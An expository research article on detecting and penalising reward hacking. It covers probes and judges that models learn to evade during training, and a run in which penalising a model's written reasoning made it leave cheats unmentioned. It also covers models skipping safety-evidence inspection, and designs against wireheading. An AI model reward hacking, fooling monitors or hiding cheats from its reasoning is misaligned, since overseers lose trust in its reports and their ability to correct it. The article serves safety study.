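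A small penalty had the same effect in Wong and colleagues' coding task. They set the penalty to half, one or two times the reward for passing the tests, which was 3. A detected cheat then earned 2, 0.5 or −2.5, while an honest attempt that compiled but failed the tests earned 0.5. The smallest penalty didn't reduce cheating. The models didn't need to evade the detector, because cheating was worth it despite the occasional penalty.

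Large penalties caused a different problem, in which the model gave up the task reward to lower its penalty. When Wong and colleagues used the largest weight and a penalty proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers. A robot might similarly stand idle because idleness passes the check. Wong and colleagues also measured the average penalty as a fraction of the other rewards during the first 20 steps, before cheating appeared. Where this fraction was higher, fewer runs cheated (a correlation of −0.65), but the models' activations also shifted further in the direction that lowered the probe's score (a weaker correlation of −0.24).

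Jiang and colleagues report no such collapse with $\lambda = 10$. One likely reason is that they trained their detectors on more than 100,000 attempts by the same model at the same kind of problem. If a detector reliably gives honest work a low score, a model can avoid the penalty without giving up the task.

### Dropping flagged answers instead

Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which removes flagged answers from the training data, so those answers have no direct effect on the model. The gate in the warehouse instead gives a gated answer a reward of 0, which can be well below its group's average, so training makes that answer less likely.

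With the probe, screening completely prevented the shift in the model's activations, probably because the model receives much less information about what the probe reacts to. But cheats that the probe missed still earned full reward, and in some runs the model learned to cheat that way. With the judge, screening worked no better than a penalty.

False alarms also matter less under screening, because a wrongly flagged answer only removes one training example and doesn't make honest work less rewarding. Even under the penalty, a false-alarm rate of 10% reduces the expected reward for an honest attempt by only 0.3 on the coding task. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold, which catches more cheats but also causes more false alarms. A deployed robot can tolerate fewer false alarms, since it might run its check ten times a second and have to abandon a delivery after each alarm.

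### Making honest work pay more

Another option is to keep the same detector and train on easier problems. Wong and colleagues compared three problem sets, and at the start of training the model solved 20% of the hardest set and 49% of the easiest. In the reward comparison for the 90% detector, an honest attempt is worth 0.8 at the 20% success rate, which is no more than cheating is worth, and 1.67 at the 49% rate.

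With no detector, every run on the hard set cheated, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set. Cheating also began about 70 steps later on average on the easy set. Expected reward alone can't explain this, because an undetected cheat earns 3.5 on either set. It probably happens because a model that often succeeds honestly gets plenty of reward for doing so before it finds the loophole. Doubling the training time on the easy set made only a small difference, so the easier problems didn't merely delay the cheating.

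Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds, added easier problems, chose a stronger judge and used the probe for screening.

- **Medical questions:** The original probe had not reduced flattery at all. The improved arrangement cut it by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with a small loss of performance. The improved judge did about as well with no loss.
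- **Biographies:** The improved judge cut invented details by 86 points, which removed the problem, but the improved probe managed only 9 points.

The biography probe caught 68% of the false claims in its own training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during the model's training. A test before the model's training would therefore have overstated how well the probe would work.

### Which detectors kept working

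Giving the probe examples of the actual cheat helped. Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to cheat, then repeated those runs with the probe in place. The model didn't cheat in any of them, and its activations didn't shift. The probe also suppressed cheating with seven new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. But this time the activations shifted by 0.32 on the probe's scale of 0 to 1, at least as much as with the original probe. A designer who counted only cheats would not have noticed that the probe was becoming less reliable.

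Four judges had similar accuracy on a fixed set of examples before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. By the end, models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the coding problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

Keeping a second judge in reserve gave limited protection because the judges' errors overlapped. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same answers.

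Jiang and colleagues had more success with a reserve detector that relied on different evidence from the one used in training. They used a detector based on word frequencies as the penalty, and the model learned to write cheats that this detector missed. At first, the detector rated a cheat as more suspicious than an honest solution 96% of the time, but by step 240 this had fallen to 14%. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions. The reserve detector, which read the coding activations and played no part in this training, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

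A detector's usefulness also depends on the labels it was trained on. Some attempts to cheat fail, for example when a model alters one test but another still catches the bug. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors trained only on successful cheats were poor at recognising attempts, and often ranked them as less suspicious than honest work. A penalty based on such a detector would not discourage a model from trying to cheat.

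### Training that left the probe accurate

Two other studies rewarded models using probes and found little sign of gaming. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations (invented facts) in long answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT. One set of probes finds claims that are probably false. The model then decides, in a separate exchange, whether to keep, retract or correct each claim. Another probe scores the retraction or correction, and the reward multiplies this score by ratings for clarity and relevance, so a low value for any one of them greatly reduces the reward, as with a gate.

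The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The trained model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, the same as before, so the reduction didn't come from making fewer claims. The reward probes also worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original model's.

However, only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model's own writing becoming more accurate. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more cautious, and 13 came from fixing the false claims. An untrained model with the same probes and inserted corrections achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half of the benefit came from using the detector outside the reward.

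During training, the reward probe read activations from a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training could not affect the score by changing its own activations, but it could still do so by changing what it wrote. Cundy and Gleave's probe also read the original model's activations, and their models still learned to word lies so that the probe did not detect them. Prasad and colleagues conclude that, in their case, learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe, but they accept that more training might change this.

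Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B to give less abusive replies to abusive comments. The model wrote five replies to each comment, a probe picked the least and most toxic, and DPO trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. An ordinary text classifier used instead of a probe reduced it to 11%.

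Training against the probes left them accurate. After training with ten probes, a held-out probe still scored a toxic reply above a harmless one 99% of the time, compared with 87% after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to tell the two kinds of reply apart favors preserving the internal differences that the probe reads.

They also tried adding the probe's score directly to the loss while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. This reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%, and the probes used in training became slightly less accurate. The experiments used one seed and 100 test comments, so some of these differences may be chance. But the success of DPO fits Cundy and Gleave's finding that a model games a detector less when it learns from a fixed set of replies.

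### Penalising the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

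Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of cheating cases in which the model didn't mention the cheating rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

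If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of cheats, cheats that the model discussed openly fell by only about 10%, while those it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably led the model to leave more of its cheats unmentioned.

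In the warehouse, this would be like penalising the robot whenever its log mentions a dirty lens. The robot could avoid the penalty by cleaning the lens, but leaving the entry out of the log would be easier, and people would lose the record that might have led them to the fault. Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

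## Avoiding the situations that set off the checks

An agent can escape a check's penalty without fooling the check, by staying away from situations where it is likely to fail. Its passes are then all honest, unlike those an agent gets by gaming a check. But if a robot keeps to familiar aisles, for example, people can learn very little from its clean record about how its sensors would do anywhere else.

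The robot could avoid a check in several ways:

- It could choose predictable jobs.
- It could decline to look, for example by turning a camera towards a blank wall or skipping an optional test.
- It could switch off a doubtful sensor. If the check only compares two cameras, switching one off leaves nothing to compare.
- It could simplify its surroundings by closing doors or turning off a flickering light.

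Some of this avoidance is harmless or even useful, since a tidy warehouse is also easier for people to work in. Avoidance becomes a problem when the robot gives up useful work, or when nobody finds a fault because the robot never went where the fault would show.

### The corridor and the duller job

Suppose the robot can choose between two jobs. One runs through a bumpy corridor and pays 1, but the shaking sets off a false alarm with probability 0.1. The other is a duller job on a smooth floor, which pays 0.6 and never sets off an alarm. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each failed check, the robot compares

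$$1 - 0.1\lambda \quad \text{with} \quad 0.6$$

If $\lambda$ is 2, the corridor is worth 0.8 and the robot takes it. If $\lambda$ is 5, the corridor is worth 0.5, so the robot takes the dull job. The two options are equally good at $\lambda = 4$, which is the difference in task reward divided by the difference in false-alarm rates. A gate would leave the corridor worth 0.9, so the robot would still take it. A constraint that tolerates less than a 10% chance of failure would forbid the corridor however large its reward.

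A suspected fault strengthens the incentive to avoid the corridor. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that a camera mounting has come loose, and that a loose mounting always causes the check to fail in the corridor but never on the smooth floor. The chance of failure in the corridor rises from 10% to 14.5%, and the break-even penalty falls from 4 to about 2.8. With $\lambda = 3$, the robot would take the corridor if it were sure of its camera, but its doubt makes it choose the dull job. The penalty therefore keeps the robot out of the corridor when a trip there would be most informative.

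Large penalties worked best against cheating in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, but the training program chose the problems, so the model couldn't pick easier ones. A robot that chooses its own jobs can pick easier ones, and so can an agent that loses reward whenever a runtime monitor steps in.

### The dark-room problem

Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued for years about an extreme version of this behaviour. According to the free-energy principle, a theory of brain function associated with Karl Friston, living things act to minimise surprise. Surprise here means the improbability of an observation $o$ under the agent's model of the world $m$, measured as $-\log p(o \mid m)$. One objection is that an animal could minimise surprise by finding a dark, quiet room and never leaving.

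*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a three-way conversation about this problem. Thornton points out that the problem is real for an agent that measures surprise from the raw frequencies of its sensory data. Friston replies that surprise depends on the model as well as the data. A dark room minimises $H(s)$, the variability of the sensations themselves, but the relevant quantity is $H(s \mid m)$, their average surprise to a particular agent. An animal whose model predicts a rich environment will find the dark room surprising and leave. Some cave-dwelling animals stay in the dark because evolution has fitted them to it.

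Sun and Firestone argued in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that this reply risks explaining nothing. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they don't linger in them, then a suitable prediction can explain any behaviour. Hunger doesn't solve the problem either, because someone sitting in the dark can predict that they will get hungrier.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that an agent holds some predictions with high confidence and acts to make them come true. Some of these are innate, such as predictions about its bodily needs. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" with a drip for nutrition and a thermostat. The room would satisfy all those bodily predictions, yet people would still want to leave. Adding predictions about friends and hikes would account for this, but Sun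 and Firestone think it covertly reintroduces desires into a theory that was supposed to do without them.

The other reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent minimising surprise over a long future has to learn about the world first, so it will accept some surprise now. Their formula for expected free energy includes a term that rewards information gain. Sun and Firestone object that the theory doesn't specify how long the future is. An agent minimising surprise over a day could behave very differently from one minimising it over a lifetime.

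A robot's designer can ignore whether the theory explains human minds, because the designer chooses the model and the time horizon. For example, the robot could have a fixed prediction that crates keep arriving in the loading bay, so that it has a large residual when idle. That would get it moving, but it amounts to rewarding the robot for deliveries. The prediction has to stay fixed, because otherwise the robot would soon learn to expect an empty bay.

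### Agents trained to minimise surprise

An early experiment showed that minimising surprise can teach useful skills. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, gave an agent no task reward at all. At each step it received

$$r_t = \log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

where $p_{\theta_{t-1}}$ estimates how likely each state is, given the states the agent has already visited in that episode. This rewards familiarity, which is slightly different from a small residual. The hands of a clock are easy to predict, but they keep moving to new positions.

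The agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, because clearing rows avoids the new patterns that keep appearing as the board fills up. It also learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. When Berseth and colleagues added the surprise term to an ordinary task reward, a walking humanoid learned faster and fell less often.

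These environments were all unstable, so an agent that did nothing would soon meet something new. Berseth and colleagues warned that in a static environment the agent may find a trivial way to keep surprise low, and they expected it to do poorly on most Atari games. Even in an unstable environment, it could get stuck. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent had to search unfamiliar hallways to reach a safe room, and it succeeded only with a bonus for visiting rarely seen states.

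Two years later, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, tested agents in small grid worlds where some rooms had flashing lights and others were empty and dark. Agents trained with the SMiRL reward turned to face the wall or stayed in the dark rooms. If a switch could stop the lights, they learned to use it.

Fickinger and colleagues then trained two policies that took turns controlling one body. The Control policy earned reward for low surprise, and the Explore policy earned reward for leaving the body in surprising situations. Control first learned to find the door and enter the dark room. Explore learned to take the body back to the flashing lights, as far from the door as possible. Control then learned to lock itself in the dark room, which made it harder for Explore to get out on its turn. Without an opponent, Control might not have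 learned to use the lock.

The mathematics is simple if each observation can come from only one state. The entropy, or variability, of the agent's observations then has two parts:

$$H(o) = H(s) + \mathbb{E}_s\big[H(o \mid s)\big]$$

The first part measures how widely the agent moves between states, and the second measures how much its observations vary within each state. An agent that minimises the total should stay in the state where its observations vary least, even if all its sensors are accurate.

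Since those two studies, researchers have mostly tried to combine avoiding surprise with seeking it. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two goals in two simple games. An agent that minimised surprise caught randomly moving butterflies but stood still in a maze, while one that maximised surprise solved the maze but avoided the butterflies. A third, adaptive agent chose between the goals before each episode, favouring whichever moved the variability of its experience further from that of acting at random. It did well in both games.

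Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, use a single objective instead:

$$\text{information gained about how the world works} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{noise that no learning can remove}$$

In unfamiliar places the first term dominates, so the agent explores. Once it has learned how a place works, it has no more information to gain and only the penalty for noise remains, so it prefers the least noisy option. A warehouse robot with this objective would visit the bumpy corridor until it understood the corridor, and would then have the same reason as before to stay away.

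A September 2026 test by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, also complicates the reply from Seth and colleagues. They put an agent that minimises expected free energy on a five-by-five grid with two unreliable food sources. The agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. It settled beside one source and mostly stayed there. The more strictly it had to choose its best action, the longer it survived, but the less it moved around. The variability of its position fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats, roughly equivalent to using two squares equally instead of 15.

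This is partly because the objective favours places where observations are reliable, and on this grid the reliable place was the food. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect such an agent to explore more widely where there is more to find out. But a robot with a similar objective might also stay wherever its cameras work best, which is where the check is least needed.

### When designers want the agent to be cautious

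In offline reinforcement learning, designers deliberately teach an agent to avoid situations where its predictions are doubtful. The agent learns from recorded experience and can't try anything new during training. Model-based methods first train a predictor on the records, then let the agent practise in the predictor's simulations. The predictor can be badly wrong about situations the records don't cover, and an agent searching for high reward will tend to find the mistakes that give it the most simulated reward.

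*MOPO*, a method from 2020, subtracts a multiple of the predictor's uncertainty from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Designers often estimate $u$ by training several predictors on the same records and measuring how much they disagree. Suppose the warehouse records never show the loading ramp, and the predictors on average predict a reward of 1.5 for taking a shortcut down it, with an uncertainty of 0.8. For the usual route, they predict 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.05. With $\lambda = 1$, the shortcut is worth 0.7 and the usual route 0.85, so the agent learns to take the usual route.

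*MOPO* (2020) proves that the resulting agent can do about as well as any policy that keeps to states where the predictor is reliable. MOReL, also from 2020, discourages the agent from leaving known regions. The method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated run as soon as it enters an unknown region. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots.

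Caution makes sense here because the agent can't go and look at the ramp. The penalty also applies to imagined trips, so it doesn't stop anyone from discovering a real fault. If the designer trains the predictors first and then leaves them unchanged, the agent can't lower $u$ by changing them. By contrast, a working robot with a self-integrity check could drive down the ramp and find out, but a penalty for uncertainty would discourage it from doing so.

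The caution has drawbacks even offline. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO often seems unable to match expert performance even when the records contain it. The method also needs a good estimate of $u$, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) warns that inaccurate estimates often make the agent perform worse and generalise poorly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that disagreement between predictors can reflect ordinary randomness as well as ignorance. The penalty could therefore keep a robot out of a corridor it knows well just because the corridor is bumpy.

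### Do language models look before they act?

Language models can also choose not to look at safety evidence. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) describes an experiment in which four models decided whether to launch systems in areas such as healthcare and fraud detection. A model could inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and cancelling earned none. The 900 scenarios varied in the probability and severity of a possible problem, the penalty for inspecting, and how the prompt described the evidence.

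When the prompt offered a named report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and o3 48%. Inspection depended heavily on the severity of the problem. For o3, it rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for severe ones. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points in any model.

Skipping inspection can be sensible under this scoring. If every problem would cause a failure, finding one in time saves 150 points, so inspection is worth 15 points when the probability of a problem is 10%, 60 points at 40% and 105 points at 70%. A model that won't give up 60 points for a report may therefore be trying to maximize its score. But the models' behaviour changed too little with the probability for them to have been calculating very carefully.

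Tafveez also tested whether the models avoided learning things because knowing them would create duties, as people sometimes do. The test used 50 selected scenarios, so the rates below show the effect of each change only in those scenarios.

| Model | Free to inspect | Inspection costs 60 points | Free, but the model must deal with any problem, which may delay or cancel the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
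| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| o3 | 100% | 18% | 40% |

When Tafveez removed the threat of delay or cancellation but kept the duty to deal with problems, inspection recovered to 86% for o3 and 96% for Sonnet. This suggests that the models were mostly avoiding the downsides of looking and the threat to their score, with little sign that they skipped inspection to stay ignorant. None of their explanations for skipping were coded as strategic ignorance, but this is weaker evidence because the coding rules gave priority to any explanation that weighed pros and cons, and a model's explanation can leave out what actually influenced it.

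The result for o3 should worry designers whatever the model's motive. When looking at free safety evidence might mean losing the launch, o3 declined to look 60% of the time, much like the robot that avoids the corridor. But the models in this study were answering single prompts that spelled out the consequences, and nobody had trained them with a penalty for what they found. The study therefore doesn't show how strong the avoidance would become under such training.

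### Making avoidance less attractive

One remedy is to **reward the robot for gathering information**. With $\lambda = 5$, a bonus of just over 0.1 for each corridor trip would make the robot prefer the corridor again. A bonus for surprise can leave an agent staring at a screen full of static, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. A bonus for learning about the corridor avoids this but runs out once the robot knows the corridor well. It would be better to reward information about the robot's own sensors, which goes out of date because a mounting can come loose at any time. Reducing the penalty for gathering evidence has a similar effect. When Tafveez removed the penalty in selected cases where a model had skipped inspection, the model chose to inspect in 91% to 100% of them.

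**Compulsory checks** stop the robot from choosing whether to be tested. Suppose it has to park at a measured floor mark after every job, and the test there gives a false alarm with the same probability $q$ whatever the job was. The robot then compares $1 - \lambda q$ for the corridor job with $0.6 - \lambda q$ for the other. The penalty cancels out, so the robot takes the corridor job however large $\lambda$ is. The check must also run when the robot is idle, or the robot could avoid it by staying idle. A test on a parked robot will miss faults that appear only in motion, so a dispatcher would still have to send the robot through the corridor sometimes.

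Tafveez's results give some support for requiring models to inspect. After inspecting, models correctly handled 88% to 100% of the problems that required a halt. But they had chosen to inspect in these cases, and they might respond differently to evidence they hadn't asked for.

Random checks use fewer resources, but they don't solve the problem by themselves. If a check runs on only one corridor trip in five, the expected penalty from false alarms falls from $0.1\lambda$ to $0.02\lambda$, and the robot will use the corridor as long as $\lambda$ is below 20. But the expected penalty for tampering also falls to a fifth of what it was. If the designer makes $\lambda$ five times larger to restore it, the robot has as much reason to avoid the corridor as before.

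The last remedy is to **drop the penalty for honestly reported faults**. The robot reports a failed check, a person inspects the sensors, and the penalty applies only if the person finds tampering. If the person clears nine out of ten false alarms, the expected penalty in the corridor falls to $0.01\lambda$, and the break-even point rises from 4 to 40. o3's inspection rate recovered when Tafveez removed the threat to the launch, which is consistent with this effect.

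This takes a lot of human time if alarms are frequent. Nobody could investigate the 97 false alarms an hour that the two healthy cameras produced with the tighter threshold. The designer has to withhold the reward for the delivery until the inspection is over. Otherwise the robot could fake a delivery, report a fault and keep the reward. The person also has to be able to tell wear from tampering, or the robot could loosen a mounting itself and report it as worn.

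## Self-consistency as a limit on which actions are allowed

Value reinforcement learning, the design mentioned earlier, permits only actions that keep two beliefs about reward equal. Everitt and Hutter proposed it in 2016 in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. It is meant to prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal to get the highest possible reading. Designers don't have to list the ways of tampering in advance.

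### Two beliefs about one reward

The agent takes a single action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. The state includes the condition of the agent's sensors and the rest of the world. A person or program with the true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state and issues the reward $u^*(s)$. If the reward sensor works, the agent observes this reward, but if the agent has tampered with the sensor, it may observe a different number.

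The agent doesn't know $u^*$. It has a set of candidate utility functions and gives each candidate $u$ a probability $C(u)$. This leads to two beliefs about the reward:

- $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, given the condition of its sensor.
- $C(r \mid s)$ is the probability that $s$ is really worth $r$, which is the total probability of the candidates with $u(s) = r$.

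An action is consistency-preserving if the two beliefs match for every reward $r$ in every state the action might lead to:

$$B(s \mid a) > 0 \implies B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

The agent chooses the most valuable action among those that pass. To value an action, it imagines observing the reward, updating its beliefs about the candidates, and then scoring the state with the updated beliefs. If $w(s,r)$ is the score after reward $r$, the action is worth

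$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r w(s,r)\,B(r \mid s)$$

### Losing at chess on purpose

In the paper's main example, a chess-playing agent can move to a neutral position or lose, and it can also alter its reward sensor. It considers two candidates, and the first is correct.

| Candidate | Probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

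Without the constraint, the agent's best plan is to lose the game and fix its sensor at 1. Only the second candidate gives a lost position a reward of 1, so the agent would become certain that losing is good. By that standard, its loss is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0. The agent would have tampered with the evidence about its goal so that it pointed to an easier goal.

This weakness is general, and learning a utility function from rewards does not by itself protect against it. The update removes every candidate that disagrees with the observed reward, so the updated value of the state always equals that reward. $V(a)$ is then the expected observed reward, and the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement learning agent.

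The constraint blocks the plan. In the lost position, $C$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3, but with the sensor fixed at 1, $B$ gives it a probability of 1. The agent may still lose with a working sensor, which is worth

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times (-1) + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The neutral position is still worth 0, so the agent now prefers not to lose.

### The proof

The theorem is that an agent restricted to consistency-preserving actions has nothing to gain from changing the evidence. The proof starts with the update. After observing reward $r$, the agent drops every candidate with $u(s) \neq r$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each remaining candidate becomes

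$$\frac{C(u)}{C(r \mid s)}$$

The agent doesn't yet know which reward it will observe. A candidate survives only if the reward is the one that it gives the state, $r = u(s)$, and the agent expects to observe that reward with probability $B(r \mid s)$. For an allowed action, $B(r \mid s)$ equals $C(r \mid s)$ and the two cancel, so the candidate's expected probability after the update is

$$B(r \mid s) \times \frac{C(u)}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u)$$

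On average, then, the agent expects to believe in each candidate as much as it does now. Putting this into the formula for value gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

An action's value now depends only on the states it might lead to and on what the agent already believes those states are worth, not on the observed reward.

The agent can still learn, because a particular reward may change its beliefs a great deal. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief that there is milk inside, but seeing some should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you look would break the rule, because you could predict what you would see.

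If the agent simply maximised the last formula without the test, it would never learn unless $C$ changed. But if designers updated $C$ after each reward, the agent's objective would change slightly at every step, and it would have reason to prevent updates so that its later actions served its present objective. The original formula avoids this problem because it scores each state with the beliefs the agent will have after the reward arrives.

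### Conservation of expected ethics

The fixed average in the proof is closely related to a principle in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015). A rational agent can't expect new evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction, because if it did, it should already have moved them. Armstrong proposed that an agent's beliefs about what is right should obey the same rule, and called this conservation of expected ethics.

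His example is an agent that thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. It has worked out that they would answer "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will still give each option a weight of one half, so causing three deaths scores 1.5. The agent therefore avoids asking and kills three people. The principle rules this out, because an agent that knows the answer in advance should already believe it.

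Armstrong also found a case the principle doesn't cover. Suppose the agent can make three of either cake or death but only one of the other, doesn't yet know which is easier, and expects to hear that the harder option is the right one. On average, the expected answer favours neither cake nor death, so the principle holds. But the agent would score 1 if it heard the answer and 1.5 if it didn't, so it still prefers not to ask. Armstrong's stronger version requires the average to stay fixed given any fact, such as "cake is easier". He was unsure how to build an agent that satisfies this requirement, and whether it is too strict to be useful.

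### The 20-state experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested their design in a small simulation. Each of its 20 states combined one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: working, reversed (so that 2 reads as −2), stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The simulation used rewards from −3 to 3 and ten candidate utility functions, and the agent could move to any state.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only from the states that passed the test, and under most settings these were exactly the states with a working sensor.

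The experiment confirms the algebra, but it was an easy test. The researchers built a correct account of all four sensor conditions into $B$ and gave the agent two states in which they knew the sensor worked. A real agent would have to learn how its sensors fail.

### Tampering that passes

The test allows any tampering that leaves the probabilities of the rewards unchanged. In the neutral chess position, both candidates give a reward of 0, so a sensor stuck at 0 and a sensor that swaps 1 and −1 both pass.

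The paper's definition doesn't support its claim that both kinds of tampering are also allowed in the lost position. A sensor stuck at 0 would show a reward that neither candidate predicts. A swapped sensor would show 1 with probability 2/3, while $C$ assigns that reading a probability of 1/3. The swap would be allowed only if the two candidates were equally likely. This fits the experiment, where the candidates' unequal probabilities usually excluded the reversed sensor.

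Everitt and Hutter consider the remaining cases harmless because the agent has no reason to bring them about. Tampering that passes the self-consistency check doesn't raise an action's value, and it usually takes effort. Altering a signal also can't make it more informative, and they expect the agent to prefer better information about its goal.

A more worrying exception arises if a candidate assigns value to a high sensor reading itself. The final formula rewards good states, and the state includes the sensor, so tampering would improve the state by that candidate's standard. Experience can't rule out this candidate because it fits every reward the agent observes. The test still blocks a sensor stuck at 1 as long as the agent gives some probability to a candidate that would score the state differently. Designers could also exclude candidates that depend on the sensor's condition, but they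 would have to know which parts of the agent's representation describe the sensor.

### From one action to many

The theorem covers only one action and one reward, and some tampering is harmless in that setting only because nothing happens afterwards. Suppose the warehouse robot delivers a crate and then jams its reward sensor at 1. If every candidate gives a delivered crate a value of 1, the two beliefs agree and the action passes the test. But the sensor will still read 1 if the bay is later emptied. If the robot applies the test one step at a time, it may have to leave the crate where it is, because any action that empties the bay would make the beliefs disagree.

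Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, extended the test to whole policies. Their agent has a reward predictor, which learns what the designers want, and a separate planner, which chooses the policy. The planner may choose a policy only if, under that policy, the reward predictor's expected future belief in each possible reward function equals its current belief. They showed that, under certain assumptions, the agent then has no direct incentive to corrupt the data the predictor learns from.

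They also warn that sometimes no policy will pass. Suppose the planner has read a memo stating that fragile crates come first, while the reward predictor hasn't and gives this a 50% probability. Any policy that shows the memo to the predictor raises the predictor's expected belief to 100%, so the policy fails the test even though the memo is genuine. One remedy is to compare the expected belief with what it would be under some default policy. Another is to use a single set of beliefs for both planning and learning about the reward. An agent built this way passes automatically, by the ordinary rules of probability, but the calculations are often too large to carry out.

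### Faults that nobody intended

The theorem also requires at least one allowed action, and the definition makes this requirement hard to meet. An action is not allowed if it has any chance, even one in a million, of leading to a state where the beliefs disagree. Almost everything a warehouse robot does carries some risk of getting dust on a lens. The 2016 paper leaves open whether the beliefs could instead match on average over the possible states.

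If $B$ ignores the risk of dust, the robot can act, but it may learn the wrong goal. The design treats each observed reward as the true value of the state, on the assumption that the sensor works unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. Suppose dust makes the robot observe 0 for a crate that is really worth 1. The update removes every candidate that gives that state a value of 1, including the correct one, and later rewards can't restore it. A designer could make the update less drastic by allowing for sensor errors, but would then need to estimate how often the sensor is wrong.

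The assumption is more plausible for elaborate forms of wireheading, which rarely happen by accident. But an agent that acts repeatedly might tamper out of curiosity. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers an agent that doesn't know whether its reward depends on its operators' satisfaction or on the number somebody enters at a keyboard. The agent would benefit from trying to take control of the keyboard, because the result would show which theory was right. The paper instead proposes an agent that judges each action by the most pessimistic of its plausible theories. If one of those theories is that reward depends on the operators' satisfaction, the agent would see taking over the keyboard as a poor choice.

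### Where the two beliefs come from

The test works only if $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensor is sound. Everitt and Hutter describe two ways to arrange this.

A designer can start with $B$, find a few states where the sensor certainly works, and choose the candidates' probabilities so that $C$ predicts the same rewards as $B$ in those states. This means solving a set of linear equations, one for each possible reward in each trusted state. In the experiment, two well-chosen states were enough to recover the probabilities of all ten candidates. But if the sensor had been faulty in one of those states, the designer would have fitted $C$ to the fault, and the test would have treated it as normal.

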